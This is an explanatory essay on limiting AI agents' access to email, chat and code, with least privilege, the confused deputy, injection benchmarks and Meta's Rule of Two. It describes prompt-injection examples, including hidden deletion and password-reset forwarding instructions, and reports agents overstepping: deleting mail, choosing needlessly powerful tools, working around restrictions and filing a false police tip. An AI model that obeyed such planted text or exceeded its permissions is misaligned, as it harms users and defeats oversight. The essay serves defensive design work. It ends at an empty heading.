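# Limiting what an AI agent can read and change in email, chat and code review

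## What does such an agent do, and what can go wrong?

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, over several steps, without a person directing each one. Companies connect agents to email, chat and code review systems so that the agents can search a mailbox, answer a question in a channel or comment on a proposed code change. Every connection lets the agent read something, and most also let it change something. The company chooses how much the agent can read and change when it sets up the connection, and the agent's usefulness and the damage it could do both depend on that choice.

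The word "agent" has no settled definition, as Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, acknowledged in a letter to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Anthropic described the common thread as agents deciding what actions to take and then taking them. Martin Fowler, who writes about software design, reports in *Agentic Email* (2026) that he has heard of people whose agents read all their email, decide what to ignore, draft some replies for approval, send others without it and arrange meetings.

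The example here is an invented firm that has 50 employees and sells software. Its assistant, an AI agent, answers support mail, posts reports in team chat and reviews code. The firm keeps its code in repositories, which are project folders with a record of every change. The table lists what the assistant could in principle reach, and who outside the firm can put text there.

| Where | How much | Outsiders who can put text there |
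|---|---|---|
| Staff mail | 50 mailboxes | Anyone who knows or guesses an address |
| Support mail | 1 mailbox, 30,000 messages | Anyone |
| Staff-only chat | 72 channels | Nobody directly, though staff paste in outside text |
| Shared chat | 8 channels | The outside guests in each channel |
| Private code | 20 repositories | Nobody directly |
| Public code | 3 repositories | Anyone, through bug reports and proposed changes |

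### From a chat message to a change in another system

Suppose a developer writes in a staff channel, "Please copy the error log from this morning's support mail into the pull request for the export bug." (A pull request is a proposed code change that waits for review.) The assistant's language model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox or edit a pull request. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, does everything else. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes the harness as the layer that connects the model to its instructions, its tools and the environment where its actions run.

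The chat service passes the developer's message to the harness. The harness assembles a text for the model from the firm's standing instructions, the developer's message and a description of each tool. A tool is a function that the model can request by name, such as "search mail" or "add comment". The model then produces a short structured output with the name of the mail-search tool and its arguments: the support mailbox, today's date and the word "export". This output has not yet had any effect outside the harness.

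The harness now runs the call. It attaches a credential, a secret string that identifies the assistant to the mail service, and sends the request. The mail service looks up the credential's scopes, which are named permissions such as "read messages" or "send messages". This request needs only "read messages". The service returns the matching mail, the harness adds it to the model's text, and the model runs again. It produces a call to the comment tool, with the repository, the pull request number and the error log as arguments. The harness sends this call to the code-hosting service with a second credential. The service finds a scope that covers comments and posts the comment. The model then runs once more and writes a short reply for the chat channel.

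Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that systems should decide permission at each tool call, for reads as well as writes. The number of tools makes this a large job. They cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 for one common connection standard, the Model Context Protocol.

The harness can refuse a call before sending it, and the service can refuse it on receipt. Harnesses often have no check of their own on individual calls. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, each one controls which tools the model can call but doesn't check whether the operator permits a particular call, with its particular recipient or amount.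 At the invented firm, such a harness would pass on a comment for any of the 23 repositories, even if the developer had a different one in mind, and only the credential's scopes could block it.

### Error, manipulation and unrequested initiative

If the firm has given the assistant a credential to read, send and delete mail in the support mailbox, support messages could be lost in at least three ways.

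The first problem is plain error. The support lead asks the assistant to remove duplicate messages. The model compares only the subject lines and deletes 400 separate customer complaints titled "Export problem". Anthropic's letter describes a similar error, in which a person asks an agent to delete last month's mail and mail from a certain sender. The person means only messages that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes those that meet either.

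An outsider can manipulate an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in content the agent reads so that it follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a customer disputing a refund might send a message containing an instruction, in white text on a white background, to delete all earlier mail from the same address before replying. The model follows the instruction as if it came from the firm. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who submits a CV for a model to score and hides in it an instruction to approve the application. The attacker doesn't need an account on the target system, only a way to get text in front of the model.

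Unrequested initiative can cause harm without an attacker, even when the model misreads nothing. For example, the assistant has to post a weekly count of open support requests, but the mailbox is nearly full and the search tool returns an error. The model deletes the 5,000 oldest messages to free space so that it can finish the count.

Real agents have taken this kind of initiative. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide in Philadelphia. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* covers a February 2026 report in which Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails without human permission.

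The Philadelphia case also shows how hard the causes are to separate in practice. Nobody asked for a tip to the police, so it counts as the model's initiative. But one could as easily blame a careless assignment, because the instructions asked the model to make up tasks and perform them on live pages. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* uses different categories: misuse by the user (through malice or carelessness), misbehaviour by the model, and outside attackers.

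A permission limit works without any of this sorting. If the assistant's mail credential carries only the scope "read messages", the model still produces a call to delete mail in all three stories, but the mail service refuses it because no scope covers deletion. All 30,000 messages stay where they are. The service checks the call against the credential, regardless of why the model made it.

Mellafe Zuvic tested a limit by writing a harmful call by hand, so the test did not depend on a model making a mistake. The call redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. The default LangChain code carried it out. A checking program blocked the identical call using a list of approved accounts, stored where the model could not alter it. Anthropic's engineers make the same argument about secrets. They say a credential that never enters the agent's environment cannot leak from it, whether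 the cause is a user, an inventive model or an attacker.

With this limit, the support lead has to delete the real duplicates by hand, and the assistant can still misreport what the mail contains. A limit on one tool also doesn't restrict the others. Anthropic's letter describes a hypothetical agent without email access that relays a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. OpenAI gives a harder case, in which an agent for processing invoices renews a lapsing subscription so that its work can continue. A check on vendors and amounts would let the payment through because the vendor is on the approved list and the amount is within the limit, even though nobody gave the agent the job of signing contracts. How well a limit caps the harm therefore depends on how well someone has worked out, before granting access, what the agent can do with its remaining permissions.

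### Least privilege

In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder set out eight design principles for computers that many people share in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of these, least privilege, is that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. They wrote that it mainly "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error".

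In one of their examples, an airline reservations clerk can make and cancel bookings but cannot print the passenger list, so a police request for the list has to go to the right level of management. The airline benefits from this limit even if every clerk is honest and careful. Least privilege also narrows an investigation. If support mail disappears and the assistant's credential cannot delete mail, the firm can look elsewhere for the cause.

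Saltzer and Schroeder paired this with the rule that a system should deny all access by default and list what it permits, because a list of prohibitions fails without warning wherever its author overlooked something. The rule suits agents well because the firm does not have to foresee every route an agent might take to a goal. Anthropic's engineers observe that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes, often around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

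The meaning of "the job" has changed since 1975. An airline booking program does the same few things every day, so its designers can work out its permissions once, but an agent's job is set by each message it receives. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, saying that the work is done. The least privilege for that request is access to one page and one comment box, and nothing else in GitLab. A follow-up request to summarise the issue needs a different set of permissions.

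Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job* restates the old principle for agents as "least agency", the narrowest capability that still completes the task. In practice, a company often grants permissions once, for everything the agent might have to do. At the invented firm, that means one assistant has standing access to mail, chat and code, though any single request uses only a small part of that access.

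### The confused deputy

Broad standing permissions become more dangerous when strangers can influence how a program uses them. *The Confused Deputy*, published by the engineer Norm Hardy in 1988, is the classic account of this. It tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file where it would write debugging information. The compiler was stored in a directory called SYSX. It also recorded usage statistics in a file there, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write to any file in the directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. One customer learned that name and gave it to the compiler as the place for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX,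 the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

The compiler used its own right to access BILL on behalf of a customer who had no such right. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy. It "serves two masters", has some authority from each, and cannot keep the two sets of authority apart.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and rejected them. The compiler could refuse to write output files in other directories, but customers had good reasons to use them. It could refuse anything in SYSX, but some people had legitimate access there, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that code. It could refuse BILL by name, but other files were sensitive too. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when someone added the licence.

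Least privilege would have helped only in part. If the compiler's own licence had covered only the statistics file, the billing records would have been safe, but a customer could still have named the statistics file as the output file and destroyed it. Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and authorises its holder to write to it. Customers who wanted debugging output would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, so they could not make it overwrite BILL without a ticket for that file.

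The support assistant is in the compiler's position because the firm supplies its credentials and strangers supply much of its input. Fowler's essay reproduces an example by the programmer Simon Willison, in which an email tells an assistant that its owner wants password-reset messages forwarded to the sender and then deleted from the inbox. If the assistant complies, it uses its own access to give the sender messages the sender has no right to read, and the sender can then take over any account whose password resets by email.

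An agent is also harder to fix than Tymshare's compiler. The compiler took a file name from the customer, while the assistant reads whole paragraphs, any of which may affect which tool it calls next. Tymshare's programmers could separate the two sources of authority in code, but a language model receives the firm's instructions and the stranger's mail as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). David C concludes that models are "inherently confusable" deputies, so designers can make an attack less likely and less harmful but should not expect to rule it out.

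A colleague may also use the agent's access to get information they could not get themselves. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) describes an employee who asks an agent to show all salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent does, and it answers. At the invented firm, a guest in one of the eight shared channels could get a summary of another customer's complaints in the same way. This problem depends largely on whether the assistant has its own accounts or acts through the account of whoever is asking.

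David C passes on a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A stranger who writes to the support address cannot open the firm's private repositories, so an assistant that has just read the stranger's mail should not be able to either. The rule is strict enough that it would have blocked the developer's request about the export bug if the pull request was in a private repository, because the model had already read a customer's message when it called the comment tool.

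## Why not rely on the model to behave well?

Access limits can stop an agent from doing useful work, such as handling the developer's harmless request about the export bug. If a model reliably ignored planted instructions and kept to its task, the invented firm could connect it to everything and let it judge each request. Models have improved fast enough that the firm should take this option seriously.

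### How often attacks succeed now

The best evidence for relying on the model comes from tests of prompt injection. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark in which attackers get several attempts to make a model follow planted instructions. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attackers given ten attempts succeeded 33.6% of the time against a model from late 2025. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1, the safety report published with the model in September 2026, puts the figure at 0.7%. Gray Swan changed the attacks in between, so the comparison is rough.

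Newer models also resist attacks better when compared on the same version of the benchmark. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 5.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 2.0% of the time against its successor, Opus 5. On a later and larger version, the attackers' success rate was 4.8% against Opus 5 and 1.0% against Fable 5.1. Cheap models, which a firm might well choose for sorting mail, are improving too, as Pogorelec (2026) reports of Claude Haiku 5.5 in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*.

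Progress has been uneven across developers. On the September version, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most others. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, a July 2026 post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog, reproduces figures showing almost no change between two OpenAI models, from 20.8% for GPT 5.5 to 20.0% for the strongest GPT 5.6.

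These percentages depend heavily on what the testers attacked and how many attempts they allowed. The table gives the results for Fable 5.1.

| What the testers attacked | Attempts allowed | Success without injection safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use, with known attacks | 1 | 0.1% | Not reported |
| The same 37 scenarios | 15 | 1.0% | Not reported |
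| 40 coding scenarios, with a trained attacker | 200 per scenario | 9.26% of attempts, 31 scenarios | 2.05% of attempts, 18 scenarios |
| The same 40 scenarios, with a stronger attacker | 200 per scenario | 56.87% of attempts, 38 scenarios | 12.80% of attempts, 36 scenarios |
| 14 computer-use scenarios, with a trained attacker | 200 per scenario | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios | 0.07% of attempts, 2 scenarios |
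| 110 browser scenarios, with attacks developed on an older model | 10 per scenario | 2.64% of attempts, 10 scenarios | 0% |

An attack succeeded if the model followed the injected instruction. In the 37 scenarios, that meant taking a harmful and irreversible action, such as sending out private data, destroying data, compromising a system or moving money. In the browser scenarios, a program checked whether the injection had worked.

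The support assistant most resembles the tool-use scenarios, since it works by calling functions such as "search mail". No attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded within 15 attempts in those scenarios, which is about as good a result as a firm hoping to trust the model could get.

The safeguards in the last column are separate from the model, though. Anthropic runs detectors that check tool results for planted instructions before the model acts on them. In the browser test, it added a classifier that blocks tool calls it flags as dangerous. The zero in that row is therefore the result with both safeguards running. Without them, attackers succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts.

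### What a small rate means for a mailbox

The firm's support mailbox holds 30,000 messages. Suppose that one in a hundred contains an injected instruction, which makes 300 attacks, and that each has a 0.1% chance of success, the single-attempt figure for Fable 5.1. The expected number of successes is 300 × 0.001, or 0.3. If the attacks are independent, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^300 ≈ 26%.

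With 3,000 attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. With 300 attacks at the unprotected browser rate of 2.64%, the firm should expect about eight to succeed. The harm from one success depends on the assistant's access, and could range from a misleading summary to a leaked password-reset message that lets a stranger take over an account.

Results for Opus 4.5 show that the attacks are not independent. A single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in 38% of cases after ten tries and in 99% after a hundred. The Decoder reports measured rates of 33.6% and 63%. The model probably resists some attacks almost every time and often falls for others, so repeating a failed attack raises the chance of success less than it would if attempts were independent.

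This clustering makes the average a poor guide to the worst case. Suppose all 300 malicious messages are copies of one text, and any given text works either every time or never. If one text in a thousand works, the expected number of successful messages is still 0.3. The chance of any harm falls from 26% to 0.1%, but if harm occurs, all 300 messages succeed. Anthropic similarly says that if a single email sent to a thousand inboxes works, it compromises every agent that summarises it.

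An attacker who can use the same model can also test messages on it privately and send the firm only the one that works. The 0.1% is an average over a fixed collection of attacks, so it doesn't measure how likely that message is to succeed. Anthropic replies that real attackers usually don't know how their target has set up its agent, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points help the firm somewhat, but they help less with a support address, because strangers are supposed to write to it and the assistant's replies may show an attacker what worked.

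### Attackers who adapt

Testing a defence against a fixed set of attacks can make it look much stronger than it is. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to get a model to break its own rules. For most of the defences, the reported attack success rates had been near zero. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

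A public contest the same year, described in *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), tested a set-up much like the support assistant. Participants could send mail to a simulated user, whose assistant could read the mailbox and send messages, and had to make the assistant send an email that the user had not requested. The 839 participants submitted 208,095 unique attacks against several models and defences, and some succeeded. The contest shows how many attacks an open mailbox can attract when people have a reason to try.

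The models in both studies are now old, so a newer test matters more. In September 2026, Anthropic published results for two versions of Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan. The second version had trained for longer and on more varied attacks. In the same 40 coding scenarios, against the same Claude Opus 5 model, the first version succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the second in 90.93%. The first result was therefore a very poor guide to how the model would hold up against the second attacker.

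Anthropic calls the stronger attacker a useful stress test but does not expect real attackers to have its advantages, because it practised on the test scenarios. That is a fair reason not to read 90.93% as a forecast. But it is hard to dismiss that, even with the detectors running, the stronger attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios against Fable 5.1 and in all 40 against Opus 5.

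The successful attacks on Fable 5.1 are weaker evidence against the model itself than those on Opus 5. In this test, Anthropic's filters for hacking-related content passed about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was on one of those requests. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself, but the filtered requests may have been the harder ones. Customers also can't choose which model answers a given request, so relying on Fable 5.1 means relying on Anthropic's filters and Opus 4.8 as well.

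Readers might expect better training to close the remaining gap eventually, as better programming did for SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Websites used to insert visitors' text directly into commands written in SQL, a database language, so a visitor could type a command where a name belonged. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database treats the text as data, whatever it contains.

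David C argues in an essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that prompt injection has no equivalent fix, because a model takes in instructions and data as one run of text. Training only makes the model less likely to treat a customer's sentence as an instruction. According to the post on Schneier's blog, developers have gotten much better at blocking specific cases, but prevention is impossible in the general case. The Decoder reports that OpenAI has also acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Some designers rebuild part of the separation between instructions and data in software around the model, which restricts what the agent can do.

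### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

An agent that perfectly resisted outsiders could still do harm on its own. If it has broad access, it might use more of that access than the task requires. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens when nobody is attacking.

They first placed 3,600 real tools on a five-level privilege scale. The lowest level covers reading public information, and the highest covers destructive or security-critical operations. The scale helped them pick eight fields of work in which powerful tools are common, such as databases and healthcare. They then generated 544 scenarios, each with one task, three ordinary tools and three stronger ones. Each scenario's stronger tools exceeded the task in one of five ways:

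- using administrator rights
- affecting more people or systems than the task involved
- making a lasting change where a temporary one would do
- skipping a safety check or approval
- exposing more data than necessary

Two language models and then human reviewers checked that each tool could complete the task alone. An agent therefore never needed a stronger tool.

The researchers also made each ordinary tool return a temporary error, such as a lost connection, on its first use and work if the agent tried it again. The stronger tools worked immediately. Each agent had up to five turns, and the researchers counted a case against it if it used a stronger tool while there was still an ordinary one it hadn't tried.

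Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. The small open model Qwen3-8B did it in 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Even the careful models did it much more often after errors. GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool in only 5 scenarios, but it turned to a stronger tool after trying one ordinary tool in 13 scenarios and after trying two in 35. In another case, the small model Qwen3-4B had to enrol a student in a biology course. The enrolment tool was briefly unavailable, so the model used an administrator's tool that bypassed the usual constraints.

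The test probably overstates how often this would happen in ordinary work, since real tools don't fail on every first use. It was also a simulation, and the standing instructions told agents they could try other tools after a failure. Nobody had forbidden the stronger ones, so the rates measure what agents prefer when they have a choice. A firm needs to know this if it plans to grant broad access and hopes the agent will use little of it.

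Yang and colleagues instructed agents to prefer the least powerful tool, to avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and to retry at the same level before moving up. The instructions made agents overreach less often, but the effect weakened once the ordinary tools began to fail, which was the situation that most often led agents to overreach.

General safety training did not reliably help either. The researchers tested a method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. It cut one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the same model's use of needlessly strong tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing harmful requests and choosing the narrower of two permitted tools seem to be largely separate skills.

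Training aimed at the problem helped more. The researchers gave models worked examples of careful tool choice, then used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to scores for its behaviour. A model earned 1 point for finishing with ordinary tools alone and 0.3 for using a stronger tool after trying all the ordinary ones. It lost a point for using a stronger tool earlier. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from 64.9% to 27.0%, with almost no loss on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. The ordinary tools in training failed once and then worked, as they did in the test, so the improvement may be smaller where tools fail in other ways.

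Suppose the invented firm's assistant has one tool that searches the support mailbox and another that searches all 50 staff mailboxes. When the support search times out, an agent with these habits may use the wider search and include employees' private mail in a reply to a customer. Even the specially trained Qwen3-8B chose a stronger tool in more than a quarter of the test scenarios. If the firm gives the assistant only the support search, with a credential that covers only that mailbox, the assistant has no wider search to choose.

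### Overstepping on real websites

Agents have also overstepped outside simulations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of action by Claude models:

- running commands on a server through a basic software flaw
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
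- using link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool that fetches web pages

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the United States. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and the behaviour much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed over the summer. The cases matter here because the models went too far while carrying out assigned work.

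The false police tip in Philadelphia is one of these cases. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions did not rule out submitting forms. The model found a tip form and wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page did not describe a suspect. The police department's system flagged the tip as spam, and nobody passed it on for investigation.

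Saltzer and Schroeder saw this weakness in lists of prohibitions. Whoever wrote the instructions thought of five dangers and missed a sixth. A model, especially a better one, might have inferred that inventing evidence in a murder case was wrong regardless of what the list contained. But the firm would be relying on that inference every time its instructions had a gap.

Limits set in software can have gaps too, as the link-shortening case shows. A shortened link hides the final destination, so checking only the address the model supplies can miss where the request ends up. Whoever sets such a limit has to test it against an agent that is looking for another way to finish its task.

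Newer models seem to overstep less. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model, released in September, as much less likely than its recent predecessors to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed its boundaries. But a model can improve in one way and get worse in another. In the coding and computer-use tests reported in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models compared. Anthropic also monitored its own use of Fable 5.1 and found the model circumventing restrictions in less than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. Even at that very low rate, a million outputs could still include almost 100 such cases.

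Bot Mutiny reports that after the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic trains the model and can change its instructions at will, but it still did not rely on training or instructions to solve the problem. The invented firm can't train or instruct the model as well as Anthropic can, so it has more reason to buy the most resistant model it can afford and still leave "delete messages" off the assistant's credential.

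## How can the possible damage be estimated before access is granted?

Almost every permission is useful for something, so the firm needs a way to judge the harm each one could do. Anthropic splits an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better models and safeguards have lowered the likelihood, but the possible damage grows with each new capability and permission. The firm can work out much of the possible damage from a list of permissions before the assistant reads any messages, though it can say little in advance about the likelihood.

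Such a list is often longer than the job requires. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage. One of its examples is an email assistant with write access to any inbox.

### Reachable surface, blast radius and completed effect

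OpenAI offers three measures for comparing agents:

- The reachable surface is the data and systems an agent can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach.
- The effective blast radius is the harm that remains possible after enforced controls.
- The maximum completed effect is the most serious outcome the agent can produce before another independent decision is required.

OpenAI applies them to an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. The agent can read sensitive records and prepare a message to an outsider, so its reachable surface is broad. If a person has to approve each message, the agent can no longer send one on its own. But the agent has already read the records by then, and rejecting the draft does not undo that.

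At the invented firm, a rejected draft might quote another customer's bank details. Those details would still be in the text the model is working from, and perhaps in the harness's logs. If the assistant could also post in a shared channel without approval, the details could leave the firm through that channel. The firm therefore has to limit what the assistant reads as well as what it sends.

It is easy to undercount the places an agent can send data. Anthropic restricted Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, to a list of approved internet addresses. An outside party then reported a way around the restriction. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's own address was on the list. An estimate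 should therefore record everything the agent can do at each address.

It can also be hard to say what counts as an independent decision. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that an internal agent gave a Meta employee inaccurate technical advice, and that employees had unauthorised access to company and user data for almost two hours as a result. Meta said nobody mishandled user data. The harm came about through a person, but someone who relies on the agent's account of a problem is a weak check on the agent, so the firm shouldn't assume that the first person involved will stop the damage.

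Writers also use "blast radius" in different ways. The book-length guide *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses it to mean what one mistake or compromise can reach before a new authorisation decision, which is closer to OpenAI's maximum completed effect. The guide lists what sets the radius, including credentials, file permissions, network routes, tool endpoints, delegated tokens, and other services that will act for the agent. This list is useful under either definition, and a warning in the prompt removes nothing on it.

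### Four questions about a proposed agent

Anthropic's July 2026 guide for security managers sets out four questions that the company's own reviewers ask about each proposed agent:

1. What untrusted content does it take in?
2. What actions can it take, and on whose behalf?
3. What is the blast radius if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something its owner does not want?
4. What can the organisation observe?

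Untrusted content is anything an attacker could plausibly write or alter. The support assistant could encounter it almost everywhere except in the private repositories. According to the guide, an agent that takes in no untrusted content has almost no agent-specific risk. That seems to understate the risk, since the agents that Yang and colleagues tested often chose more powerful tools than they needed when nobody was attacking them.

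The guide distinguishes agents that only read from agents that also write, and it treats code execution and network access as further capabilities. The possible damage also depends on whose account the agent uses. Mistakenly promising a refund from the support mailbox is embarrassing, but the promise may be harder to withdraw if it comes from the chief executive's mailbox. An assistant with access to every mailbox could send it from either.

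Anthropic suggests estimating the blast radius with a quick calculation, scope times severity. Scope runs from one file to the whole organisation, and severity from an anomaly or annoyance to a data exposure or a true incident. Neither factor has a unit, so the result is useful only for ranking risks. Giving an employee a misleading summary of one message is small in scope and only an annoyance. Posting one customer's complaint in another customer's channel is also small in scope, but it exposes data. Permanently deleting the mail in every mailbox scores highest on both factors.

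Observability means the firm can tell the agent's actions from a user's and find them in the system it uses to investigate incidents. If the assistant reads staff mail through employees' own accounts, the mail log may not show whether the employee or the assistant opened a message. Anthropic cites a Ponemon Institute report in which organisations took 67 days on average to contain an insider incident. An agent can delete a mailbox in minutes, so poor logs increase the damage and make it harder to explain.

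The Australian Signals Directorate gives stricter advice: organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out the support assistant, because customers' complaints contain personal details. Jason Clinton, who wrote Anthropic's guide, warns that when security managers refuse, employees connect agents anyway, without logs and generally without an off switch. That is a real danger at a firm of 50 people and a reason to approve some version of the assistant, but it does not justify giving that version access to every mailbox.

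### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two shorter rules identify dangerous combinations of permissions. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker places instructions in the untrusted content, and the model follows them, collecting the private data and sending it out through the external channel. Removing any one of the three features stops this attack.

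The routes by which data can leave are the hardest to recognise, because any tool that makes a web request can send data out. An image or a link is enough, since its address can contain the stolen text. An assistant without permission to send mail can therefore still leak data if it posts a link in chat and someone clicks it. Willison has collected dozens of such attacks on commercial products and notes that vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route out. A firm that combines tools from several vendors has to find and block these routes itself.

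Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

A session here means one continuous run in which the model keeps the same working text. An agent that needs all three properties in one session should not run autonomously and needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

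In Meta's example, a hypothetical assistant called Email-Bot summarises new mail, reads the existing inbox and sends replies. A spam message tells Email-Bot to gather the inbox's private contents and forward them to the attacker. The attack can succeed if Email-Bot has all three properties. The table shows how limiting it to each permitted pair stops the attack.

| Properties kept | Restriction on Email-Bot | Where the attack stops |
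|---|---|---|
| B and C | It processes mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | The spam never reaches the model |
| A and C | It has no sensitive data or systems, as in a test environment | The model may obey, but there is nothing worth stealing |
| A and B | It sends only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | The model may collect the mail but cannot get it to the attacker |

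The support assistant can't use the first pair, because its job is to read mail from strangers. To use A and C, it would have to handle each customer's message in a separate session with no access to anything else of value. That might work for simple questions, but the assistant could not search earlier complaints. A and B fits the job best. The assistant reads the support mailbox and writes drafts, and an employee sends them. Anthropic recommends a similar default for a personal email agent that also uses web search results.

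The developer's request about the export bug involves all three properties. The assistant reads a stranger's message, which contains a customer's private data, and then adds a comment to a pull request. Under Meta's rule, someone would have to approve the comment or check it in another reliable way.

Meta also allows an agent to change pairs within a session, provided the change cannot complete an attack. In its example, an agent starts with A and C so that it can use the internet, then loses the ability to communicate when it gains access to internal systems. The support assistant could likewise search the web for an error message. The harness would then turn off web access, posting and sending before the assistant opened a private repository, and the assistant would write its explanation as plain text for the developer who asked.

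An instruction from a malicious web page might still be in the model's working text, but it could not be used to send data out. The switch can't be reversed within the same session, because restoring web access while the private code is in the working text would bring all three properties together. To search the web again, the assistant needs a new session with an empty working text.

### Harm that the rules miss

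The lethal trifecta covers only data theft. A customer asking for a refund could hide an instruction to delete earlier mail, and the agent could follow it without any way to send data out. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledges this gap and welcomes Meta's addition of "change state", which covers deletion.

He also noted that the diagram in Meta's version labelled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the ability to change state as "safe", although that pair can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, including those that hold no private data. An agent without B can write and communicate freely, but only with systems that don't matter for its user's security, such as an isolated sandbox. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

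The reply answers the objection, but it makes the rule harder to apply. Suppose the assistant can reach only the three public repositories, where it reads strangers' bug reports (A) and can change the code (C). If customers install software from those repositories, a malicious change could harm them. The repositories are then sensitive systems, so the assistant has all three properties even though it has no private data. The firm therefore has to judge how much harm an agent could do through each system before it can say which properties the agent has.

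Meta says that its rule does not protect against agent mistakes or excessive privileges. The rule stops an attacker's text from causing a serious effect, but an agent can make mistakes without an attacker. Fortune (2026) reports that Summer Yue, a director of alignment and safety research at Meta, told an OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and then watched it delete her inbox. In Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Yue suggests that her inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, in which the software compresses a long session so that the model can continue.

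Restricting that agent to mail from trusted senders would have satisfied the Rule of Two, since only B and C would remain, but the agent could still have deleted the inbox. Yue had asked for a confirmation step, but only as an instruction to the model. An estimate should count a confirmation step only if something outside the model enforces it.

### A baseline estimate for the support assistant

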